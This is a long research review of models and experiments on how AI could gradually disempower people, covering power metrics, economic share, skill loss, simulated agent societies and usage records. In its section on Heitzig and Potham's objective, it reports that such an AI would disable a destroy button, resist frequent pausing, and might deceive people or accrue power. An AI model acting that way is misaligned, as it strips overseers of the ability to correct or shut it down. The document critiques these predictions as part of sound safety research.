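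Arrow's theorem does not address AI or change over time. Most real boards and parliaments avoid its conclusion by sometimes deciding inconsistently, and no theorem shows that they will drift towards a single coalition as they adopt AI. Showing that the end state would be permanent also requires further assumptions. In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons to expect permanence: AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. All three are plausible, and organizations could investigate the second and third now. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations monitor their coalitions over time and assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

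### Empowerment as channel capacity

The second approach starts with one person. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with an agent's actions as the input and the later states of the world as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry into the later state:

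$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later state, and $I(A;S')$ is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose among the available actions.

If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Eight reachable states give 3 bits, and two give 1 bit. Empowerment is lower when results are partly random. If a person has two buttons, and each produces its intended result 90 percent of the time and the other button's result 10 percent of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If each button produces either result half the time, empowerment is zero, however many times the person presses them.

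Because this definition does not depend on what the agent wants, it is easy to apply to people whose goals are unknown, but trivial choices can score higher than important ones. For example, a person who controls three light switches can reach eight states and so has 3 bits of empowerment, while a person with the casting vote in a yes-or-no referendum on going to war has 1 bit.

The measure is also a poor gauge of ordinary democratic power. A single voter in a national election almost never changes the result, so that voter's empowerment over the outcome is close to zero whether the election is free or a sham. The coalition metrics work better here because they measure what voters can do together.

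### An AI objective based on human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) cite Kulveit and colleagues among those who warn that AI decisions can gradually disempower people. In response, they design an objective for an AI system that would preserve human power. They reject plain channel capacity because it is not clearly linked to people's ability to attain goals.

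Their AI system does not try to learn what people actually want. It considers a wide range of goals that people might have, each defined as a set of states of the world in which the goal has been achieved. It also needs a model of how people would behave if they pursued each goal, including their mistakes and social norms. From this it estimates $C_h^g$, the probability that person $h$ would attain goal $g$, with a discount for delay. It then combines a person's chances of attaining all these goals into a measure of individual power:

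$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g (C_h^g)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty, individual power is $\log_2 k$, the same as empowerment in the deterministic case. The parameter $\zeta$, which is greater than 1, gives extra weight to reliability. Heitzig and Potham favor setting it to 2. At that value, the person with two buttons that work 90 percent of the time has about 0.70 bits of power, ignoring the discount for delay.

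The next step combines the power of different people:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi$ controls how much inequality lowers a distribution's score. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each produce a score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is the same, but the score falls to about −0.09. Higher values protect the least powerful more strictly. At $\xi = 20$, no gain to a million people with one bit each would compensate for taking away one person's last yes-or-no choice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

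Finally, they combine present and future power:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over possible futures. The parameter $\gamma_r$ gives less weight to later times, $\eta$ penalizes futures in which power is plentiful at one time and scarce at another, and $\rho$ penalizes uncertainty. The AI system tends to choose actions that raise $L$ but does not always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because the metric will almost certainly miss some important aspect of power, and a system that fully maximized the metric might sacrifice that aspect.

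These formulas follow largely from axioms, such as the requirement that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the score. The proofs show that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept a formula of this kind. They cannot show how much inequality a society should tolerate, so whoever sets the formula's parameters has to make that judgment.

### The behavior the objective predicts

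Several of the predictions are desirable. In one example, the AI system chooses how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. Under plain empowerment, the system would offer as many as possible, but under the new objective it would offer roughly $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the intended option. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, that is about six.

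The system would also check commands before obeying them. If a person makes mistakes 10 percent of the time and mildly dislikes delay, it would ask for confirmation once. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the discounted chance of the person getting the right result is about 0.89 with no confirmation and 0.96 with one. A second request would lower it slightly by adding delay and another chance of error. Heitzig and Potham also predict that the system would make binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond. They expect it would usually share resources equally.

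The predictions about shutdown are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to let people pause it, unless it predicts frequent pauses or people depend heavily on its help. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because using the button would permanently end that help. In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. If there is a real chance that the person would use the destroy button, the system disables it, and leaves the pause button working only if the probability of a pause at each step is below about one in eleven.

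That threshold looks too high. In the appendix, Heitzig and Potham calculate the value of each state by raising the number of bits to a power, but the formulas above make the value exponential in the number of bits. If $\xi$ and $\eta$ are both 1, the formulas imply that the system would leave the pause button working only if the probability of a pause was below about one in a thousand. In both calculations, the more helpful the system is, the stronger its reason to stop people from pausing it, so such systems would be hardest to switch off in a society that relied on them for most of its decisions.

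The system might also deceive people about one another's behavior if false beliefs would help them achieve more, for example when distrust keeps everyone from cooperating. It could unintentionally gain power over people by producing research that helps them a little and itself a great deal. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they raise total human power as the metric defines it. But if systematic deception can raise the metric, that counts against using it to measure human power.

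Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and worry that an AI system's model of people could drift into "wishful thinking". They leave large-scale methods and experiments to later work, although other researchers have tested empowerment in small simulated maps called gridworlds.

The paper also leaves out people's ability to affect other people's power, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. They mention in a footnote that researchers could define the power of groups. This omission matters a great deal for civilizational alignment, since much of politics consists of people influencing what others can do. The framework has many humans but only one AI system, so in ARCHES's terms it concerns multi/single delegation.

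*Polarization by Design* (2025) models some of the missing influence. Elites need majority approval and can pay to change what the public wants, and AI makes persuasion cheaper. A single elite has reason to divide the public, and does so faster as the cost falls. When two elites compete, each may instead have reason to foster cohesion, to lock in its own position and keep the other out. Overall, competition could increase or reduce polarization. In both cases the majority remains an all-human decisive coalition, so counting coalitions would not reveal that an elite had shaped its preferences.

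### Wages and ownership

Economic models usually define influence more narrowly, as income or wealth. According to lydianottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, the 2025 paper's only chart follows an economic scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates every task and the human share of income collapses. Korinek and Suh also described a scenario in which people keep their share, at least initially. The scenarios differ in whether the complexity of useful tasks has an upper limit. If it has none, people can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over easier ones. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Korinek and Suh conclude that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

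*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) turns income into an explicit measure of power. It defines human economic power as the fraction of all labor income that humans receive:

$$P_h = \frac{w_h L_h}{w_h L_h + w_{AGI} L_{AGI}}$$

Here $w$ stands for wages and $L$ for the amount of labor, from humans and from AGI. The definition is clear enough for others to use. But the paper assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AGI labor grows, so the loss of power follows directly from that assumption. The measure also excludes income from property, so a retired couple living on dividends from an AI company would have no economic power.

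In Stiefenhofer's model, in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, people can lose or keep their economic relevance, depending on how the cost of expanding AGI changes with scale. If costs are sublinear, so that doubling the amount of AGI less than doubles the cost, AGI can accumulate without limit, and wages and employment collapse. If costs are superlinear, expansion eventually becomes too expensive and people stay relevant. This is more useful than assuming that human relevance will decline, because engineers and accountants can estimate how the costs of computing, energy and data change with scale.

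*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which humans and advanced AI systems each accumulate capital, and the AI systems respect human property rights. Even so, the human share of the economy gradually vanishes because the AI economy grows faster. For example, if people started with 99 percent of all capital and their capital grew by 2 percent a year while the AI systems' capital grew by 20 percent, the AI systems would own more than half within thirty years. After fifty years, people would own about 3 percent, although their capital would have grown to 2.7 times its original amount.

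This separates two questions that objections to the 2025 paper tended to combine. Stable property rights could make people richer in absolute terms and still leave them with a negligible share of total wealth. Whether they would then lose influence depends on what they need the money for. Running a hospital takes a certain amount of money, however rich everyone else is. But success in an election campaign or a bid for scarce land depends on what rivals can spend, so a shrinking share would matter much more there.

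### Skill and shared knowledge

People might also lose influence because they stop practicing the skills they need to exercise it. This happens to institutions in Sahoo's model of policy myopia, whose main equation allows no recovery.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) has a more informative model of a similar process, because capacity in it can recover. It concerns the ability to adapt, $z$, on a scale from 0 to 1. People build this ability by exploring problems for themselves, and AI assistance can replace some of that exploration. The effect of a little more assistance, $a$, on the rate at which ability changes is

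$$\frac{\partial \dot z}{\partial a} = -\alpha\left[\eta z^{\gamma}(1-z) + \rho z\right]$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is positive when AI replaces exploration, and in that case more assistance always slows the growth of ability. One simple equation with this property is

$$\dot z = \eta s z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z, \qquad s = 1-\alpha a$$

where $s$ is the amount of exploration that people still do. The first term represents learning, and the second represents loss through lack of practice. As an illustration, set $\gamma$ at 2 and $\eta$ at four times $\rho$. If people do 60 percent of the exploration themselves, anyone who starts with an ability above about 0.21 moves towards 0.79, and anyone below 0.21 declines towards zero. If they do less than half of it, everyone declines towards zero.

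The threshold therefore comes from the balance between learning and loss, whereas Sahoo imposed his point of no return from outside the model. The threshold also implies that reducing assistance to a safe level would not be enough for people who had already fallen below the lower threshold. They would need training or a period with much less assistance.

The damage can spread from individuals to their community. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions require both shared knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make the effort to learn for themselves also add to the shared knowledge, but agentic AI, which carries out tasks for its users, gives them less reason to make that effort. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can bring a net benefit, but very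 accurate AI can do more harm than good by eroding shared knowledge. A tipping point is possible because the community has to keep learning just to maintain what it knows.

This working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, gives a precise version of a central claim by Kulveit and colleagues, that a choice can make sense for each person and still leave society worse off. It also shows that this can happen without competition. A related paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), models the gap between what AI agents can do and what humans can check, with human time as the basic constraint. If that gap grows, a human majority on a committee offers less protection, because its members may have to vote on proposals they cannot evaluate.

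### Where the models need data

A theorem can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and identify the one it depends on. Stiefenhofer's result narrows a broad argument about machines and wages to a question about the cost of expansion, and the equation for adaptive ability narrows another argument to the sign of $\alpha$. If AI assistance led people to explore more, as a good tutor does, $\alpha$ would be negative and more assistance would strengthen their ability. Only measurements can determine which case applies, and the answer may differ between occupations.

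Coalition metrics present a harder problem because decisiveness concerns what a group could do if its members agreed, and most records show only what the group did. Suppose five loan officers can formally reject an AI system's recommendations by majority vote, but they accept 98 percent of them. They might be deferring to the system, or the recommendations might be good. A bank could find out by inserting deliberately bad recommendations into a trial with no real customers and counting how many the officers reject. Without such a test, an analyst might conclude that the officers have control when they are deferring to the system, or that they have lost control when they are sensibly agreeing with it.

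The models also tend to leave out events that could interrupt the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. The model assumes no external disruptions apart from limited resources. A strike, a war or a change of government could make such a projection wrong even if the mathematics is correct.

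The largest gap in these models is the link from economic to political influence. Several show conditions under which people lose their wages or most of their share of wealth, but none derives a loss of control over the state from that. The argument for gradual disempowerment needs that step. A model could include it by making a government's responsiveness to its citizens depend on where its revenue comes from. Researchers could then use tax records and policy outcomes from many countries to estimate how strong that dependence is, and whether it is weaker where governments face competitive elections.

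## Experiments with simulated agents and human subjects

Empowerment, the measure of how much a person's choices affect what happens to them later, can also be used in experiments. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI assistant that helps one person while a second person shares the same space, to find out whether an assistant that serves its user well can reduce the influence of someone who didn't ask for its help.

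### A bystander on a small grid

Their collection of simulated worlds, Disempower-Grid, consists of five-by-five maps with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, score a point on reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block them both, and the assistant can move the boxes. Route-planning programs, not human subjects, play the user and the bystander, and they never change their behavior in response to the assistant.

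Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on one of two objectives, using a standard reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization. Empowerment maximization rewards the assistant at every step for the user's estimated empowerment, so the assistant doesn't need to know where the user wants to go. Goal inference rewards it for helping the user towards the goal the user appears to have. Neither objective gives any weight to the bystander.

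To estimate a person's empowerment in a given position, the program tries each of their possible moves many times and lets everyone act at random for the rest of a three-step look-ahead. It then calculates how much the person's first move reveals about the square where they end up. A walled-in bystander ends up in the same square whatever they do, and scores zero. The program repeats this throughout an episode of fifty steps and adds up the results, counting later steps slightly less. If $J_B$ is the bystander's total, the disempowerment that a trained assistant causes is

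$$D_B = J_B^{\text{random}} - J_B^{\text{trained}}$$

where the first term is the bystander's total when the assistant acts at random. A positive $D_B$ means that the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less influence than an aimless one would. Yang and colleagues generated 100 maps for each of four sets of assistant abilities and counted how often this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Maps with disempowerment, empowerment maximization | Maps with disempowerment, goal inference |
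|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The clearest result came when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The bystander lost influence on 96 of 100 maps when the assistant used goal inference, and on 27 of the same maps when it used empowerment maximization. With goal inference, the assistant repeatedly froze a bystander who tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant maximizing empowerment gains little by doing this, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander wanders at random. When the assistant could only move adjacent boxes, the choice of objective made no significant difference.

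The other figures are harder to interpret. Any drop in the bystander's total counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect would score about 50 percent by chance. With 100 maps, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the rates of 43, 49, 56 and 58 percent are all compatible with no effect, and 61 percent is borderline. At 27 and 31 percent, the bystander usually did at least as well as with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues call disempowerment a general phenomenon, but the table firmly supports it only for the assistant that infers goals and can freeze people.

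They also examined what the assistant did on maps where the bystander lost the most. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. One that could push and pull sometimes built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never had a goal there. This last case comes closest to the argument for gradual disempowerment, because the assistant did not work against the bystander but had nothing to gain by helping.

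The look-ahead could miss some of these losses because it makes the assistant act at random too. An assistant that was ready to block any move the bystander made would look harmless until it blocked one.

### The cost of protecting the bystander

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 maps where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander on 106 of them. Maximizing the sum of the two people's empowerment raised the bystander's on 52 percent of those 106 maps and made no significant difference to it on the rest. The user earned significantly less reward, and the bystander earned significantly more.

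The same user-only objective disempowered the bystander on at most 56 percent of the earlier maps. The rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of map, so no single figure describes how often assistants disempower bystanders in general.

The remedy also requires someone to decide how much the bystander counts. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Heitzig and Potham's formula would penalize unequal power more strongly than a simple sum does, but someone would still have to make that choice. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take, which may be unrealistic.

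This setting has two people and one assistant, so it is multi/single rather than multi/multi. Even "multi" overstates how many people delegate, because the bystander delegates nothing, just like the translator whose clients switch to software.

Yang and colleagues cite the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues for the idea that such effects could add up to gradual disempowerment. Their methods come from older work on empowerment, assistants that help without knowing a person's goals, and the side effects of AI systems. The connection to the disempowerment literature is weak, since most of the design would make sense without it.

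A real bystander could complain, leave, or get an assistant of their own. Yang and colleagues name adaptive bystanders as an important extension, which is practical because training one assistant on one map takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. Giving the bystander their own assistant would turn Disempower-Grid into a small multi/multi experiment, which might show whether two assistants protect both people or just compete for the same boxes.

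### Simulated societies

In his list of projects, *gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, Raymond D asked for much larger simulations, with hundreds of AI agents. He acknowledged some interesting existing work and thought there was a lot of leverage in making such experiments very easy to run. The existing work mostly concerned how groups settle on conventions, such as a shared name for an object. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published a study of this in *Science Advances* in 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that strong collective biases can emerge among agents that seem unbiased individually, and that a committed minority can overturn an established convention.

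A convention and a norm can produce the same behavior. People might all contribute to a common fund because they think they should, because contributing benefits them, or because everyone else does. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to distinguish these explanations by having twelve language-model agents play a public goods game for twenty rounds in groups of four. Each agent received 10 units per round and could put any number of them into a common pot, which grew by 60 percent before the group split it equally.

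Each unit an agent put in the pot therefore returned only 0.4 to that agent. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 16. If one gave nothing while the other three gave everything, it finished with 22 and the others with 12.

In some runs, the researchers privately asked every agent after each round what others typically gave and what one ought to give, then included the answers in the agent's next prompt. Across four small models, with ten runs per model and condition, this raised average contributions by between 0.58 units (GPT-4o-mini) and 1.39 units (Mistral-7B). Adding group discussion did not reliably raise contributions further, but it increased agreement about what was typical. The spread of opinion fell from 0.85 to 0.10 with discussion, and from 0.74 to 0.32 without it. Agents agreed less about what one ought to give. After adversarial agents disrupted the group,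 expectations recovered faster than behavior.

Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions influence the agents as well as measure them. An agent that has just written that people ought to give 7 units may give more simply because that sentence is in its prompt. Even so, the experiment gives researchers who study human influence a useful warning that an institution's behavior can stay the same after the reasons for it have changed. The study has no human players. It draws mainly on social science research about norms and cooperation, though it also presents the behavior of whole agent populations as an alignment question.

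*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) suggests that some groups of agents cannot escape a bad but stable arrangement, which was another of Raymond D's questions. In one set of 25 runs, fifty agents influenced one another's opinions about gender self-identification. Groups that started evenly divided consistently moved towards supporting it, but when a large majority opposed it at the start, nearly every group stayed opposed. A few adversarial agents could also push a population past a tipping point, and the population did not recover after the manipulation stopped.

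The paper's label for the opposing position, "misaligned", depends on a political judgment about a disputed question, but its finding about tipping points does not. Together with the finding about committed minorities, the tipping-point result implies that a small, determined group can redirect a population of agents for better or worse. That matters for human influence if such agents handle much of a society's communication, but the experiment included no people, so it did not test whether they would lose or regain influence.

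In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a resource for twelve rounds, following the protocol of an earlier experiment with humans. Cooperation that held among equals did not carry over to settings where some agents could act earlier or had greater rights to extract the resource. The agents could not communicate, punish one another or form coalitions, which real communities often do to restrain a powerful member. The result shows that current models do not cooperate reliably without institutions, but it is little evidence of whether human institutions would fail.

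### How culture might pass through AI

In one experiment on cultural drift, reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked the model gemma-3-12b-it to improve human-written posts on several political topics, including 400 posts on feminism. The model's edits shifted the average stance towards "in favor" on every topic except atheism, where the stance shifted the other way.

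The direction of these shifts did not always match the opinions the models expressed when asked. On atheism, for example, the models expressed a positive view but tended to make posts less favorable to it. Asking a model for its opinions is therefore not enough to predict how it will shift the posts it edits. The shift in favor of abortion also depended on the instructions, weakening and then reversing as they became more conservative.

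The study used real posts, but no human subjects decided whether to accept the edits. Someone who disagreed with the new wording might restore the original. Whether such shifts accumulate would depend on how often people notice them and whether different models' edits shift posts in the same direction. The study comes from research on opinion and online communication.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines what happens when people also influence the model. It hypothesizes that models learn beliefs from their users and then reinforce those beliefs, until society stagnates. It reports several "progressively realistic" simulations in which language models played both the users and the adviser. In one, the researchers told the simulated user that it was talking to a knowledge authority.

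If the user model defers because of this instruction, the simulation may show what follows from deference, but not how readily people would defer. The researchers appropriately presented the simulations as a way to learn how lock-in *might* happen.

### Are simulated people enough like people?

Raymond D hoped that simulated societies would help explain human interaction as well as AI. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compares language-model agents with the players in an earlier human experiment, a repeated game in which people decided whether to cooperate with their neighbors in a network. The agents reproduced the overall pattern of cooperation, but not the range of individual behavior or the way people's choices changed after they had cooperated or defected.

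A model that matches the total for the wrong reasons can fail as soon as conditions change. This is a serious problem for research on disempowerment, which is about conditions that have never occurred. The researchers also mixed in agents that acted at random, which helped them interpret the mismatch. They suggest that a realistic model of human cooperation may need some inconsistent or non-strategic behavior, which a competent AI agent lacks.

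The choice of model also shapes the society. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes worlds of fifty agents that could interact freely. In the reference version, an agent kept up contact with about three partners and had 58 percent of its sustained contact with one of them. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept up contact with 39 of the 49 possible partners and did not favor any one of them. Researchers who test only one model might therefore draw conclusions about AI societies that are true only of that model.

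*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction among agents can produce biases whose strength and form vary with the number of agents, and that some risks may appear only at intermediate or large group sizes. A safety test with ten agents might therefore miss a problem that arises with a thousand. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) adds two more variables, how agents are connected and how much of the past each one remembers.

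These difficulties are ordinary for a young experimental field, and researchers can address them by repeating an experiment with other models and sizes. The work belongs mainly to computational social science and to research on cooperation between AI systems. It overlaps with what Raymond D wanted, but conventions, conformity and the management of common resources were established subjects long before his list.

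### The preference for AI-written text

One experiment does share an author, Jan Kulveit, with the 2025 paper. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tests whether AI systems would favor sellers and writers who use AI. Its method comes from studies of job discrimination in which employers receive matching applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. In place of applications, the experiment used descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a human and versions by five language models.

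The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. The prompt asked which product, paper or film to recommend, not which text was better. Human judges made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, the results were:

| Item | AI systems choosing the item with the AI text | Humans choosing the item with the AI text |
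|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the text, the gap was still large for products, at 66 percent against 29, but disappeared for films. The human figures are rough because only thirteen people served as judges, six for each type of item. Laurito and colleagues call the human part of the study preliminary.

The paper describes two ways in which AI systems' preference for AI-written pitches could hurt people. If AI remains an assistant, anyone who wants to sell something may have to pay for AI writing help to get past the buyer's assistant, which the paper calls a "gate tax". If AI agents become independent traders with exclusive access to the best models, they might increasingly deal with one another and leave human traders out. The experiment supports the premise of both scenarios, that AI systems often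 have this preference, but it did not include a market with prices, repeat customers or buyers who return bad products.

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models were never told who had written a text, so the result might not reflect recognition of AI authorship. In *Reply to Yu et al.* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues accepted that the models might be reacting to a characteristic style. They defined the bias as the gap between AI and human choices, and argued that it would harm people equally whatever its cause.

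The cause makes little difference to a seller who loses a sale, but it matters more for the remedy. If models respond to style, a human seller can have any model rewrite the pitch, and the only remaining disadvantage is the cost of the rewrite. If each model instead preferred its own writing, sellers would have to find out which model each buyer used.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with the original data and reproduced every published value from 21,828 valid choices. He found that the models share a taste for AI writing but show no clear favoritism towards their own. A model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from that text's general appeal and the model's general liking for AI writing, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points but could easily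 have missed one of 3.

A shared taste makes it less plausible that traders with exclusive models would shut out everyone else, because a person with an ordinary model could write in much the same style. But text by some models won considerably more often than text by others, so access to a model that writes better could still be an advantage.

Żatuchin also found that order often mattered more than content. In the runs with suitable records, position determined about 40 percent of the typical model's choices. Since every pair appeared in both orders, this effect pulls the results towards 50 percent and probably hides some of the preference for AI text. A seller might therefore gain as much from a better place on the page as from a better description.

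This experiment does well on the tests for research. The gap between human and AI choices is a defined quantity, the result could have been zero, and an outsider has checked the data and used it to answer a new question. But the experiment cannot have come from the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, because its first version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), appeared six months earlier and already discussed the marginalization of human workers. Both the experiment and the later argument came from Kulveit's research group. The models tested are now old, so somebody should repeat the experiment with current ones and far more human judges.

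### Choosing under a supposed prediction

People's beliefs about AI can also change their choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) demonstrated this in four online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both.

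Participants knew that the contents were already fixed when they chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. Yet in the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had set the contents. In the larger second study, the shares were 42 to 45 percent with the supposed AI predictor and 15 percent with a random process. A short conversation with GPT-4.1 beforehand made no difference. The supposed AI predictor made no predictions.

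Naito and Shirado report that this behavior cut earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 percent compared with always taking both boxes. The loss is a range because the dollar was a quarter of the available money if Box B was full and all of it if Box B was empty. About 43 percent of participants in the AI conditions gave up the dollar, but so did about 18 percent in the random conditions. Subtracting that share leaves a loss of roughly 6 to 25 percent that AI might explain.

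Naito and Shirado think many participants gave up a certain dollar because they treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. On that reasoning, taking only Box B is evidence that it is full. If $q$ is the probability that the prediction is right, the expected payoffs are $3q$ for Box B alone and $4-3q$ for both, so Box B alone looks better only when $q$ is above two thirds.

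Participants on average put the AI's accuracy at 62 to 63 percent, just below that threshold. People who took one box held much the same beliefs about accuracy as people who took both, so those beliefs cannot explain the behavior by themselves. Naito and Shirado propose that people also differ in how strongly they feel bound to act as they expect themselves to act. That could be right, but some participants may have found it more natural to cooperate with the predictor, or have enjoyed the gamble. Those who took one box did tend to be more willing to take risks.

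The third study used stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and an application for freelance work. People gave up the guaranteed benefit in 10.6 percent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 percent with a prediction from an AI and 36.6 percent with a prediction from a human expert. On this evidence, replacing human experts with AI would make the effect smaller in each case. AI could still increase the effect overall by making predictions cheap enough to use for decisions that no expert would have examined.

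In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the result each time. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, anyone who took only Box B got nothing, and fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on. In the last round 31 percent still did, twice the share in the random condition of the second study. Across both versions of the fourth study, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 51 to 59 percent even though its predictions never changed, which Naito and Shirado compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could produce much of that rise, since people would also stop taking only Box B if a random device kept leaving it empty, but the fourth study had no comparison group with a random device.

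This research comes from decision theory and psychology, and it involves one person and one supposed AI system that gives no advice. Real advice contains information, so following it is often sensible, whereas here the researchers could be sure that a participant lost money by taking one box. That certainty is the experiment's main strength, but it also makes the result hard to apply to a patient or a voter, whose best choice nobody knows for certain.

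### People and agents in one group

Most of these experiments involve either many AI systems and no people, or people interacting with a single system. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) put people and language-model agents in the same groups and let them develop shared expressions. The agents did not serve as mediators or advisers. This experiment is the closest of them to the multi/multi setting in ARCHES, although the people did not delegate anything to the agents.

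When agents made up a small share of the group, they adapted to the humans' language and helped the group agree sooner. When they made up a large share, the group still reached strong agreement, but on expressions that were more abstract, less informative and less connected to human experience. People in these groups also resisted the agents' expressions less. The paper attributes the change to small adaptations that accumulated, each reasonable at the time.

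This is similar to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the paper is framed as extending research on AI persuasion and mediation. A person who adopts a slightly vaguer word to be understood may not feel threatened, which bears on Jedlička's objection that people would push back. Consistent with this, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that groups of AI agents shifted users' stated opinions more than single agents did.

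A shared vocabulary in an experiment is much easier to give up than a job or a vote, and participants can leave when the session ends. Removing the agents halfway through a session would help test whether people can recover lost influence, because they could either return to their own expressions or keep using the ones the agents introduced.

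## What records of deployed AI systems show

People in an experiment know that a researcher is watching and that the session will end, so researchers need records of ordinary use to learn how often people hand over their judgment in everyday life. AI companies hold most of these records. *Who's in Charge?* draws on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. It therefore has a clearer connection to that paper than any of the experiments do.

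### What the study counted

Situational disempowerment, the study's subject, can affect a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It could press her to rank jobs above wildlife, against her own values. Or it could misstate a position she had worked out for herself in a letter it drafts to the council. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to understand the world or to judge and act by their own values, so someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by this definition.

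Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. They also rated four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. Each rating is none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

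| Rating | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |
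| Attachment | The user has no sense of identity without the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through a day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |

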